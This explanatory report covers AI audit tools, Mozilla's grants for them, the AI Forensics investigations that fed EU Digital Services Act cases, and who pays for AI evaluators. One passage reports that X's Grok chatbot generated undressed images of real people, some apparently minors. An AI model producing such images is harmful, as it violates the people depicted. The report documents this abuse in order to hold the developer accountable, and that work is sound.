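# The Mozilla Technology Fund and the tools for auditing AI systems

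## Algorithmic audits and the survey of their tools

An algorithmic audit is an independent evaluation of an AI system against stated expectations. Its purpose is accountability, meaning that the people who build or run the system face consequences for how it behaves and whom it affects. Journalists, academics, campaigners, regulators, consultants and companies' own staff audit systems ranging from hiring software to social media feeds. Between 2022 and 2024 the Mozilla Technology Fund, a grant programme of the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gave small grants to open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). Its 2023 round funded audit tools. Mozilla also backed research into which tools auditors have and which they lack.

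Two early audits are still the standard examples. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica examined a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2018 the Gender Shades project compared how accurately commercial software classified the gender of people with lighter and darker skin. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, describes such audits as pivotal in building advocacy around the harms of AI.

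### What counts as an audit

Lawmakers use the word "audit" loosely. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, "audit" in a legal provision may mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by an independent body with access to the relevant data.

The computer scientist Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow, defines audits more narrowly, as evaluations "with an expectation for accountability". Evaluation here means measuring a system against a claim or a standard. Accountability means judging the people who made the decisions, which can lead to anything from a light redesign to a complete recall. Under this definition, a researcher who only measures a model's error rate has not audited it.

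The Mozilla Foundation's glossary for Raji's project defines an audit tool broadly as any resource that supports the inspection of algorithms, including benchmark datasets and documentation templates as well as programs. The glossary also distinguishes between internal and external auditors. Internal auditors are usually employees or contractors of the organisation whose system they examine. They check compliance with the law and the organisation's own principles, and they try to limit its liability. External auditors often have no contract with the organisation. They want a material change, such as a product update or a recall, on behalf of the people whom the system harms. Internal auditors tend to have full access to a system before its release, while external auditors see little of its inner workings and have to study it from outside.

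Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, distinguish internal from external auditors by whether they work under contract to the company being audited. The "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires for large online platforms therefore count as internal, because they work under contract to the platform. Birhane and her co-authors treat independence as distance from the engineers, so even a team inside the company can carry out an audit if it is separate from the people who built the system.

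### How the survey worked

Raji launched the Open Source Audit Tooling (OAT) project in February 2022 because audits were very hard to carry out. Auditors worked in isolation, using tools they had made themselves or mainstream ones that did little for accountability. The project's three planned phases were to survey and classify existing tools, look for ways to fill the gaps (such as a public challenge or a Mozilla hub for tools and datasets), and launch the most promising option.

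Victor Ojewale, Ryan Steed, Briana Vecchione, Abeba Birhane and Raji published the survey as *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), which combines a catalogue of tools with interviews. They began in August 2022 with academic audits, news articles, government reports, legal case files and existing lists, where they found 148 tools. They grouped these by their use in an audit. When a group seemed to have too few tools, they searched Google and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, until they found no new kinds. They had added 181 tools by October and another 61 by September 2023, for a total of 390.

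For the other half of the study, the researchers held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including large technology companies, startups, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and civil-society groups. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered the tools practitioners used and the obstacles they faced.

The sample is clearly skewed towards the West, as the authors acknowledge. They found interviewees through their own professional networks and then through referrals. Twenty-two of the interviews were with people in North America and five with people in Europe. The authors searched in English, and most of the tools they found come from Western organisations. Test searches on the Chinese search engine Baidu and with regional keywords found nothing further, but the authors think it likely that tools from other regions exist and that their method missed them.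 They are probably right, because the World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis*, a report on AI governance tools, covers examples from Africa, Asia and South America.

The catalogue includes only tools that someone has publicly listed or advertised. About 78% of them are free and open source, and that share would surely be lower if companies' private tools were counted.

### The seven stages of an audit

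Ojewale and colleagues sorted the tools into seven audit stages, listed roughly in the order the work is done. An audit need not include all of them.

*Harms discovery* comes first, because an outsider may not know which systems are in use or whom they affect. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, helps auditors choose a target. But such databases mostly record harm after it has happened, and often second-hand.

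*Standards identification and management* means deciding what the system ought to do. One example is Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, which is unusual because its makers designed it with practitioners. Most tools at this stage are documents, and only 8% include code or data.

*Transparency infrastructure* consists of interfaces and databases through which a company lets outsiders examine its models or data on its own terms. Google's AI Test Kitchen, for instance, gave people controlled access to the company's models.

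*Data collection* covers ways to get evidence without the company's help. One is the sock-puppet audit, in which an auditor creates simulated users who differ in one trait, such as age, has each visit the same pages, and compares what the platform shows them. Auditors run these audits with Selenium, a program that operates a web browser automatically. Another method is data donation, in which real users hand over records of what a platform showed them.

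*Performance analysis* is the measurement itself. Fairlearn, an open-source package, can compute the gap between a model's approval rates for different groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15.

*Audit communication* means explaining an audit's results to a wider audience. Google's Facets, which displays the contents of a dataset visually, is one of only two tools in this category.

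*Advocacy* means pressing for action on an audit's results. For example, the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub connects people who fight algorithm-driven cuts to public benefits.

The February 2024 version of the paper gives these counts, with the stages in two groups:

| Stage | Tools | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 45 | Accountability |
| Standards identification and management | 195 | Evaluation |
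| Transparency infrastructure | 13 | Evaluation |
| Data collection | 43 | Evaluation |
| Performance analysis | 126 | Evaluation |
| Audit communication | 2 | Accountability |
| Advocacy | 14 | Accountability |

The paper's best-known finding, that there are about six times as many tools for evaluation as for the rest of the audit, is based on its counts for each stage. The evaluation stages add up to 195 + 13 + 43 + 126 = 377 tools (the paper gives 376), and the accountability stages to 45 + 2 + 14 = 61. Together these counts exceed the 390 tools in the abstract, and a later version gives a total of 435, but the ratio is close to six in both versions.

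The ratio may overstate the imbalance, because standards documents account for over half of the evaluation group and many are statements of principle that take far less work than software. Without the standards stage, the ratio is 182 to 61, or about three to one, which is half its original size. The survey may also undercount the tools that campaigners and lawyers use. They do much of their work with ordinary tools, such as mailing lists and case databases, and few of these would appear in a search for "audit tool".

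Two recent entries in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* would both fall in the evaluation group, though two entries are too few to show a trend. One, from November 2026, is a beginner's program that uses Fairlearn to compare approval rates between groups. The other, from October 2026, matches obligations under the EU's AI Act to the evidence an auditor would expect.

### What auditors lacked

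Even where tools were plentiful, the interviewees had trouble with them. Among their most frequent complaints was that data was hard to get. Reddit and Twitter had begun to charge high prices for the interfaces researchers used to collect posts. Platforms that granted access often asked for a study's purpose in advance, which gave them a chance to prepare. One civil-society auditor complained that access usually goes to people "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

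For-profit companies built 75% of the transparency tools but only 19% of the data-collection tools. About 74% of the data-collection tools are open-source, compared with 25% of the transparency tools.

Some interviewees wanted companies to be more open. One wanted platform data and conditions in which researchers could run controlled experiments. A journalist disagreed, telling Ojewale and colleagues that "inside access can actually be a trap" because it gives such a limited view. The journalist preferred to analyse a system's outputs, since those are what affect people's lives, but also wanted an "inspectability API", a compulsory standard interface through which researchers could test how a platform treats different profiles and places. So the disagreement is less about access than about who sets its terms. Outputs can show that a platform treats two groups differently, but often not why,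 and an auditor may need the company's records to find out.

Auditors who collect their own data have more freedom but also more work. Scrapers, the programs that copy information from web pages, "break all the time", the journalist said, and someone has to keep repairing them. The news organisation The Markup had to build its data-donation tool, Citizen Browser, from scratch. Cleaning the data is also slow. A government auditor said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and how to join them. The survey found no tool made for this part of an audit. Interviewees asked for long-term funding for maintenance, and one suggested that tools should have expiry dates.

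They also doubted some of the methods. The most popular performance-analysis tool on GitHub was SHAP, which uses an idea from game theory to estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. An input's score is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. The arithmetic is sound, but critics cited in the paper argue that the scores are easily misused and may be a poor basis for judging whether a procedure was fair. A government auditor had a related worry about methods that vary a model's inputs, because the resulting combinations may not describe any real person. Outsiders cannot always check the tools' methods, since 30% of performance-analysis tools are proprietary, compared with 22% of all tools.

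According to the abstract for *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop talk that draws on the same survey, evaluation tools often work in a single language and out of context, so they miss how models behave in the real world.

Auditors wanted people affected by a system to take part, but they had few tools for this. Only six of the standards tools helped affected groups set the standards. More recently, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, designing audit tools with educators in Hawai`i.

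All the interviewees agreed on the need for shared infrastructure, and some now exists for governments. Britain's National Audit Office and its counterparts in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands have produced a common catalogue for auditing public-sector AI.

### Legal risk to outside auditors

Scraping and data donation can break a platform's terms of service, and platforms have enforced those terms. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a data-donation tool. The company at first implied that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, required this, but it backtracked after the commission called that inaccurate.

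Interviewees also feared prosecution or lawsuits. Their main concern was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, which covers "unauthorized" access to computers. As Ojewale and colleagues read it, an auditor who violates a platform's terms could be criminally liable, and the Act contains no clear exemption for public-interest research. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the law on behalf of researchers who wanted to create fake accounts for audits.

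One civil-society auditor said that companies had not often taken legal action, but expected more cases as audits became more threatening. Auditors need legal help even when no one sues them. The journalist described the amount of legal work needed to release a single tool as "insane", and would have preferred an exemption from the Act to the researcher access that the Digital Services Act promises. Internal auditors face a different risk, because their employer can dismiss or demote them.

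### From finding to consequence

Even a completed audit may change nothing. Interviewees said that some audited organisations had blocked publication or narrowed an audit's scope. The survey found no registry where auditors could post their reports for journalists and activists to use. The auditors also named obstacles that no tool would remove, chiefly a lack of funding. One argued that the design of an audit should include the penalties that follow it.

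For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 audit practitioners. About 62% used existing tools such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. More than 65% lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in its summary, most auditors did not publish their findings, which makes common standards harder to develop.

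The remedies that Costanza-Chock and her co-authors propose are mostly legal and institutional. They want the law to require independent audits against clear standards, and to make auditors disclose the key parts of their findings for peer review. They also want people to be told when an algorithm is making decisions about them, and to have a standard way to report harm. Audits would involve the groups most at risk of harm, and auditors would be evaluated and perhaps accredited.

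Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, mainly from computing conferences, and compared them with the work of journalists, civil-society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They left out papers that studied fairness in the abstract, without a particular system or anyone to hold responsible. Even so, they concluded that only a subset of audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Recalls, redesigns, bans and new policies were fairly uncommon results. In their account, whether an audit had an effect depended on its design, method and institutional setting as well as the accuracy of its measurements.

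The three studies are not independent, because the same five people wrote the tool survey and the paper on audit outcomes, and Raji also worked on the 2022 study. The academic sample leaves out journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, where some influential audits appear. Still, the conclusion fits the constraints on both kinds of auditor. Internal auditors have access but are usually chosen and paid by the organisation they examine, while external auditors are free to publish but lack data, money and legal protection. The AI Now Institute objects on these grounds to policies that rely heavily on audits, arguing that such policies place the burden on those with the fewest resources and may entrench the industry's power.

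In their survey, Ojewale and colleagues advise auditors to take the inexpensive step of publishing specific demands with their results, such as a recall, a product update or a change to the marketing. They recommend this because earlier research found that such demands strongly affect how the audited company responds.

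## What Mozilla's fund paid for and where those tools fit

The Mozilla Technology Fund made its awards in three yearly rounds. The 2022 round supported five projects on bias and transparency in AI, including one on voice assistants and one on TikTok's recommendations. In March 2023 the Mozilla Foundation announced awards of up to $50,000 each for eight audit-tool projects. The 2024 round gave $50,000 to each of ten environmental justice projects, such as a tool for detecting methane leaks. In *What's Ahead* (2024), Mehan Jayasuriya, the Mozilla programme officer who wrote up the fund's results, put the three-year total at more than $1 million. About $400,000 of that went to the audit tools.

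Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, both Mozilla fellows at the time, helped identify audit tools as an underfunded field and design the call for proposals. Applications opened on 6 September 2022, weeks after Raji's team began collecting tools for its survey, and the team finished counting a year later. The fund therefore could not have used the survey's final figures and relied on the two researchers' judgement of what auditors lacked.

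In its call for proposals, the Mozilla Foundation gave two examples of projects it might fund. One was a crowdsourcing tool for collecting data about a platform's prices or recommendations. The other was an "observatory" that would let journalists see which content a social network promotes or suppresses. Both would gather evidence without help from the company being studied, as do half of the projects Mozilla chose.

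### Projects that collect evidence from outside

AI Forensics, a Paris-based non-profit formerly called Tracking Exposed, studies how TikTok and YouTube choose the videos they recommend. Its researchers scrape what a service shows to different users under different conditions and compare the results. They had already released most of their tools as free software, but the code was hard to work with and had little testing or documentation. Mozilla funded them to turn the code into a toolkit that other researchers could use, especially in the global south.

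CrossOver, by the Finnish company CheckFirst, runs sock-puppet audits. Volunteers host devices in their homes that simulate ordinary users of sites such as YouTube, Google News and Reddit and record what the sites recommend. Running the devices from homes presumably makes the simulated users look like real local ones. Where a platform offers an official data feed, CheckFirst compares it with what the simulated users saw. After a pilot in Belgium, CheckFirst planned to add 14 devices across seven other French-speaking countries and regions, including Mali, Morocco and Quebec, and to look first at topics such as Russian influence and energy prices. With an average of two devices per place, CrossOver can show that a platform recommended a piece of disinformation there, but gives only a rough idea of how often.

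Gigbox depends on gig workers donating their data. A driver for Uber or DoorDash can see their own jobs and pay but not what the app offers to anyone else. The Workers' Algorithm Observatory, the US group behind Gigbox, asks workers to pool their records so that they and their allies can study the app's behaviour. Drivers could, for example, compare their pay for trips of similar length to see whether the app paid some of them less.

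Countering Tenant Screening does something similar for renters. Landlords buy reports on prospective tenants from screening services, which do not disclose how they reach their conclusions. Wonyoung So, who leads the project, set out to collect these reports and the experiences of renters whom landlords had turned down, and to work out from them what data and rules the services use. The collection could expose errors and patterns in the reports, but it could not show how common the errors are among all renters, since those denied a home because of a report have the most reason to contribute.

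### Projects that test and document systems

Evaluation Harness is a common interface for testing language models. A user connects a model to it once and can then run any of its tests, because the program sends the questions, collects the answers and calculates the scores. Researchers who wanted to run 20 tests on 10 models would need 200 programs if they wrote separate code for each pairing. With a common interface, they need only 30 connections, one for each model and one for each test.

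BigScience, which Mozilla lists as the harness's team, had mostly used existing datasets, and had tested models with either no worked examples in the prompt ("zero-shot") or a few ("few-shot"). It planned to add summaries in several languages, along with human judgements of them. A text has no single correct summary, so researchers need human judgements to check whether an automatic score reflects a summary's quality.

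Zeno, from Carnegie Mellon University, lets users explore a model's behaviour in more detail than a single score allows. It has both a programming interface and a visual one, so people who do not write code can use it too. For instance, an auditor of speech-recognition software might sort its transcripts by the speaker's accent and find a high error rate for one group despite a good average.

Reward Reports is a form of documentation for systems whose effects build up over time. Most AI documentation covers a model's outputs but not what happens as people respond to them. The designers of a video recommender, for example, might assume that people who watch for longer are more satisfied. But the recommendations influence what people watch, and the new viewing data changes the recommendations. In a Reward Report, the designers write down what the system optimises, what feedback it receives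 and what they expect to happen. They or an auditor can later compare this with what the system did. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Reward Reports suits internal auditors best because it needs the designers' cooperation.

AI Risk Checklists builds on the AI Incident Database, the public collection of reports of harm. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs both projects, planned to use the database's records to list risks for auditors to look for. An auditor would then estimate how likely and serious each risk was. Several commercial audit firms have such checklists but keep them confidential, and the Collaborative wanted an open version.

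### The eight projects on the survey's map

Ojewale and colleagues placed Tracking Exposed, Gigbox and the AI Incident Database in their survey. The other placements below are inferences from what each project does.

| Project | Stage of the audit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Data collection | Survey (as Tracking Exposed) |
| Gigbox | Data collection | Survey |
| CrossOver | Data collection | Inferred |
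| Countering Tenant Screening | Data collection | Inferred |
| Evaluation Harness | Performance analysis | Inferred |
| Zeno | Performance analysis | Inferred |
| Reward Reports | Standards identification and management | Inferred |
| AI Risk Checklists | Harms discovery | Survey (for the AI Incident Database) |

Half of the projects collect data, compared with only about a tenth of the tools in the survey. Only one project deals with standards, the audit stage with the most tools. The fund's emphasis on data was a good choice, since interviewees in the survey often complained that data was hard to get.

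The fund did less to address the survey's best-known finding, the shortage of tools for the accountability stages. Seven of the eight projects belong to the evaluation group, which is close to the survey's ratio of six to one. None serves mainly to communicate an audit's results, although So considered running a campaign as well as building a tool. None builds transparency infrastructure either, which is less surprising because companies make most of it themselves.

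### Grantees and the Digital Services Act

In August 2024, Jayasuriya deferred the results of the 2023 round to later reports. By then, two of that round's grantees, AI Forensics and CheckFirst, were supplying evidence to help enforce the EU's Digital Services Act.

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The European Commission enforces these rules itself, as Steve Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026). It can request information from a company, open a formal investigation and issue preliminary findings before it decides whether the company has broken the law. The largest platforms must also deal with "systemic risks", such as risks to elections and mental health. An outside auditor who finds evidence of such a risk can take it to a regulator that can impose fines.

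In April 2024, ahead of the European Parliament elections, AI Forensics searched some 30 million adverts in Meta's public Ad Library for political ones that the buyers had not declared as political (*No Embargo In Sight*, 2024). Meta's moderators had caught fewer than 5% of the undeclared political adverts. A single pro-Russian campaign had reached about 38 million accounts in France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024.

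The Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta 13 days after the study came out. According to The Financial Gazette, a Commission official cited AI Forensics' findings when explaining the case. In its *Annual Report 2024*, AI Forensics calls the study "a catalyst" for the investigation. That seems fair, but the Commission had probably begun work earlier, because 13 days is a short time to prepare formal proceedings. Meta said it had been acting against the campaign since exposing it in 2022.

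CheckFirst joined AI Forensics for a follow-up study shortly before the elections. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian disinformation campaign targets Facebook users ahead of EU elections*, the two groups found another 275 political adverts that had reached more than 3 million Facebook users in May alone. AI Forensics reports that the work led to an official partnership with the Commission to gather evidence for its case. The Commission has since issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok breached their transparency obligations, including the duty to give researchers access to data. It was still investigating the other suspected breaches when it announced these findings.

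Mozilla can take only indirect credit for the Meta case. The evidence came from Meta's Ad Library, and Mozilla's grant was for a toolkit to study TikTok and YouTube. The grant's support for a team of experienced auditors may have mattered more than the software it paid for.

The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. It objected to X's paid blue checkmarks, which it considered deceptive, to the poor state of the platform's advertising database, and to X's restrictions on researchers' access to public data (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). Better advertising records and data access would directly help outside auditors.

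AI Forensics also contributed evidence to this case. Its director, Marc Faddoul, called the organization "a pivotal actor" in an interview with Anna Ströbele Romero, *We can have retaliation against us*. The claim is hard to check because the Commission normally keeps its evidence confidential, according to Tech Policy Press's *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. EU DisinfoLab, itself a civil society group that studies disinformation, also considers civil society "crucial to providing evidence" in such cases.

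The case also exposed AI Forensics to a new risk. Faddoul said that the Commission had to give the file to X, and that the US Department of Justice then obtained it and leaked it with his organisation's name unredacted. He may have meant the House Judiciary Committee, whose website has a copy of the Commission's decision. Either way, AI Forensics couldn't control the release, and it feared harassment because Elon Musk, X's owner, had attacked the fine in aggressive posts. Faddoul said the Commission gives the group no legal protection. He wants a "safe harbour", a legal exemption for public-interest research, similar to the one American auditors wanted from their country's anti-hacking law.

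### The Grok investigation

AI Forensics' most prominent recent audit examined Grok, the chatbot built into X. In late 2025 users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them. For *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics collected about 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, and 50,000 posts that mentioned it. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated ages from appearance alone, so that figure is less certain than the others.

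X and xAI, Grok's developer, changed the product within weeks. DW reported that they limited image generation to paying subscribers and blocked users from making images of real people in underwear or swimwear in places where this is illegal. When AI Forensics measured again on 13 and 14 January, the share had dropped below 10%. But the group also found, in *AI-Generated Image Abuse*, that Grok's own website and app would still produce far more explicit pictures than the version on X, so an audit of X alone would have overstated how much had been fixed.

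On 26 January the Commission opened a formal inquiry into X over the images, as Jennifer Rankin (2026) reported in *The Guardian*. AI Forensics was only one source of pressure, alongside a wide public backlash, but its figures gave reporters and regulators a measure of the problem. According to Suzanne Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Grok made and users spread at least 23,000 sexual images of children. In December 2026, she still treated the inquiry as an open test of whether the Commission can enforce the Act.

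### How far to trust the claims of impact

Much of the evidence for AI Forensics' influence comes from the organisation itself, and some of it is weak. In 2024 its researchers found that Meta had distributed more than 3,000 pornographic adverts, although its systems quickly removed similar images when ordinary users posted them. AI Forensics writes in the annual report that a US senator demanded an explanation from Meta's chief executive "following our investigation", but the headline of the news article it links to credits a report by 404 Media, a technology news site. AI Forensics also says that its tests of chatbots' answers about elections prompted new safeguards that send users to official sources. This is plausible, but AI Forensics is the only source for it. The Meta advertising case is better supported, because a Commission official confirmed the connection.

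The organisation has grown since Mozilla's grants. Its budget rose by nearly 50% in 2024, and it won a share of two Commission contracts to monitor the largest platforms. It remains an external auditor, but it now depends partly on a regulator for its income. Faddoul said some of its work for regulators is still unpaid.

It has also kept its tools running. In 2024 its developers bought more hardware, updated their scrapers to handle changes in the platforms' interfaces, and open-sourced a program that generates large numbers of test prompts.

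### Mozilla's own assessment

In Mozilla's *2022 Impact Summary* (2024), Jayasuriya calls the 2022 round a success and reports that four of the five projects (80%) saw increases in "sustainability, contributors and users". The projects reported these gains themselves to Mozilla, their funder. Jayasuriya does not give the size of the increases or compare the projects with similar ones that had no grant. An increase in users also would not show that an audit had changed a company's conduct.

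The grantees' comments are more informative. Mozilla had offered to pay for maintenance as well as new features, and the Fair EVA team used the money to pay contributors, improve its code and write documentation. TheirTok, an art project about TikTok, built one of the first tools for collecting data from real, logged-in users of the app, and other artists have since adopted it. Jayasuriya presents this as a reward for taking "risky bets" on new projects.

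One group was involved in three of the fund's first 13 awards. Tracking Exposed took part in two of the five projects in 2022, according to the Mozilla Foundation's list of grantees, and won another grant in 2023 as AI Forensics. It has had real influence, so the repeated support looks justified, but the group's record is a poor guide to what a typical grant achieved.

### The Incubator

In November 2025 the foundation launched an Incubator for projects that have a working prototype but not yet the users or income to last. According to its article *Good tech needs more runway* (2025), teams receive grants, coaching and introductions to other funders. Teams in the "Build" track already have some users and want more, and the strongest can move to a "Sustain" track with a larger investment. Birhane is on the Incubator's advisory committee.

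Three of the first four teams came from the Technology Fund's environmental round. The fourth, Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina, makes EDIA, the only tool in the group for auditing AI bias. People without technical training, including members of affected communities, can use it to look for bias in large language models.

The Incubator's 2026 round is about AI and democracy. Mozilla chose ten projects from 1,073 applications in 114 countries. Each gets $50,000, and two will later receive another $250,000 apiece. The total of $1 million is close to what the Technology Fund awarded across its three rounds.

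Algorithmic accountability was one of the round's priorities, but the round's theme is broader than auditing. Mozilla wants to find out whether AI can strengthen democracy if people build it differently, and many applicants proposed tools for public participation, fact-checking or tracking legislation. The Mozilla Foundation lists the auditing and governance of AI systems among the most competitive areas for grants in its account of the *Democracy x AI Cohort*.

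## Who pays for audit tools and independent evaluators

Money for outside scrutiny of AI comes from four main sources. Public-interest foundations such as Mozilla pay for audit tools and investigations. Philanthropists worried about advanced AI pay for safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. Governments run their own evaluation teams, and some developers pay outside firms to examine them.

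### Public-interest foundations

In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Mozilla, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* describes a pooled fund and grants that members make themselves. The five areas of work it lists are democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Security includes holding the makers of driverless cars and automated lending systems to high standards, which comes close to auditing.

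The pool made its first grants, worth $8 million, in May 2026. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, ten organisations received $500,000 each. The other $3 million went to AI Civics, a programme that will hold community discussions in libraries about how people want AI to be used. None of the grants is specifically for audit software. The closest fund the AI Now Institute's policy research on accountability and the Pulitzer Center's training of journalists who report on AI. MacArthur has separately given AI Now $2 million (Almeida, 2026). AI Now, however, is a critic of policies that rely heavily on audits.

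Humanity AI (2026) announced in September that the pool's next $10 million is for community-led projects in education, labour and the arts. This leaves out democracy and security, where many audits of platforms and lenders would fit. Applicants must also be non-profits based in the United States, which appears to exclude AI Forensics and CheckFirst, the two Mozilla grantees whose evidence reached European regulators. A project like Gigbox, in which gig workers combine records of their pay, would have a better chance of funding.

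### Philanthropy for safety evaluators

Philanthropists spend far more on AI safety. The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, estimates that Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025 and will make $1 billion in 2026. By comparison, Humanity AI's whole pledge averages $100 million a year. The bulletin's figures are often best guesses, and they cover research and policy work as well as evaluation.

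Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs tests of AI models, depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, which total about $48 million and make up more than 95% of the donations listed with an amount. The latest grant, in October 2026, was for $22.7 million, over 50 times what Mozilla spent on its eight audit-tool projects.

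Epoch has also worked under contract for AI developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It discloses these contracts. Before taking on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which could give it a stake in companies whose models it tests.

Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research rather than through applications, so its staff have a large say in which evaluators survive and what they study. Some people close to the organization are uneasy about this. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a dominant funder "a single point of failure" and recalls the damage done when the FTX Foundation, another large donor, collapsed.

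### The evaluations that developers report

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) examines 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and matches each evaluation cited in them to an evaluator and its funders. The cards cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card.

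The same outside evaluators assess multiple developers, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is more concentrated than chance would explain.

The study can map only what evaluators and funders disclose, so developers may fund more of the outside work than the figures suggest. It also starts from developers' own documents, so it misses the many outsiders whose work no developer cited. Outside scrutiny is therefore less scarce than the documents released with models suggest. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 248 third-party sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and labour, which developers' own reports covered only sparsely.

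### Government evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute, the leading example of public funding, has been building a team to design and run its own evaluations since November 2023. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the institute has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. They estimate that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has between 21 and 50 staff, and that Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, has 15 to 20.

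An institute with a public budget does not need to please donors or clients, but its government can set its priorities. Brundage and colleagues note that governments often specialise in risks that match their national interests. Most governments publish little about what they find, though the UK institute publishes more.

Public money also does not guarantee access to a company's models. Developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so any evaluator that wants to test the next model, whether a state institute or a small non-profit, has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

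### Payment by the developer

Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture have announced the largest sum specifically for outside evaluation. In September 2026 Anthropic hired Accenture to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice the UK institute's budget.

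Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and said that pooled or government funding would be better than this arrangement, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture has many other clients and could presumably survive without Anthropic's fees, but its new evaluation business has good reason to keep the client that helped launch it.

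| Payer | What the money buys | Scale | What the payer can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest foundations | Audit tools, investigations and policy research | $8 million in Humanity AI's first pooled grants | Which subjects and regions get attention |
| AI safety philanthropists | Safety evaluators, research and policy groups | About $400 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, for all AI safety work | Which evaluators survive and which risks they study |
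| Governments | State evaluation teams | £66 million a year for the UK institute | Priorities and what the team publishes |
| Developers | Evaluations of their own models | At least $1 billion over five years from Anthropic | Choice of evaluator, terms of the work and future contracts |

### Should developers pay their auditors?

The main objection to developers paying their auditors is that auditors who compete for a company's contracts have a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can become "rubber stamping" and that the bias may be unconscious.

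*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the present market to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies had an incentive to be generous. Investors relied on the ratings, and many securities backed by risky mortgages turned out to be worth far less than the ratings implied. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* draws the same lesson from the collapse of the energy company Enron, in which thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

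In an appendix on alternatives, Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers:

- insurers
- a pool of money that a regulator administers
- businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work
- an industry-wide levy
- some combination of these

Brundage and his co-authors recommend no particular funding model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. But they see particular promise in insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk and so want accurate audits. That works only if insurers cover AI risks, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude such risks. An insurer would also have little reason to pay for audits of harms that never lead to a claim.

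Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes AI companies pay into a common fund, with fees on a sliding scale. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan of the tests they intend to run. A committee independent of the companies would choose among them, and the fund would pay the winner as it completed agreed stages of the work, whatever the results. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick its own. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block this work.

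Compulsory payment matters in this plan because voluntary funds depend on continued goodwill. Meta, for example, put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust separates Meta from the board members' contracts, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money.

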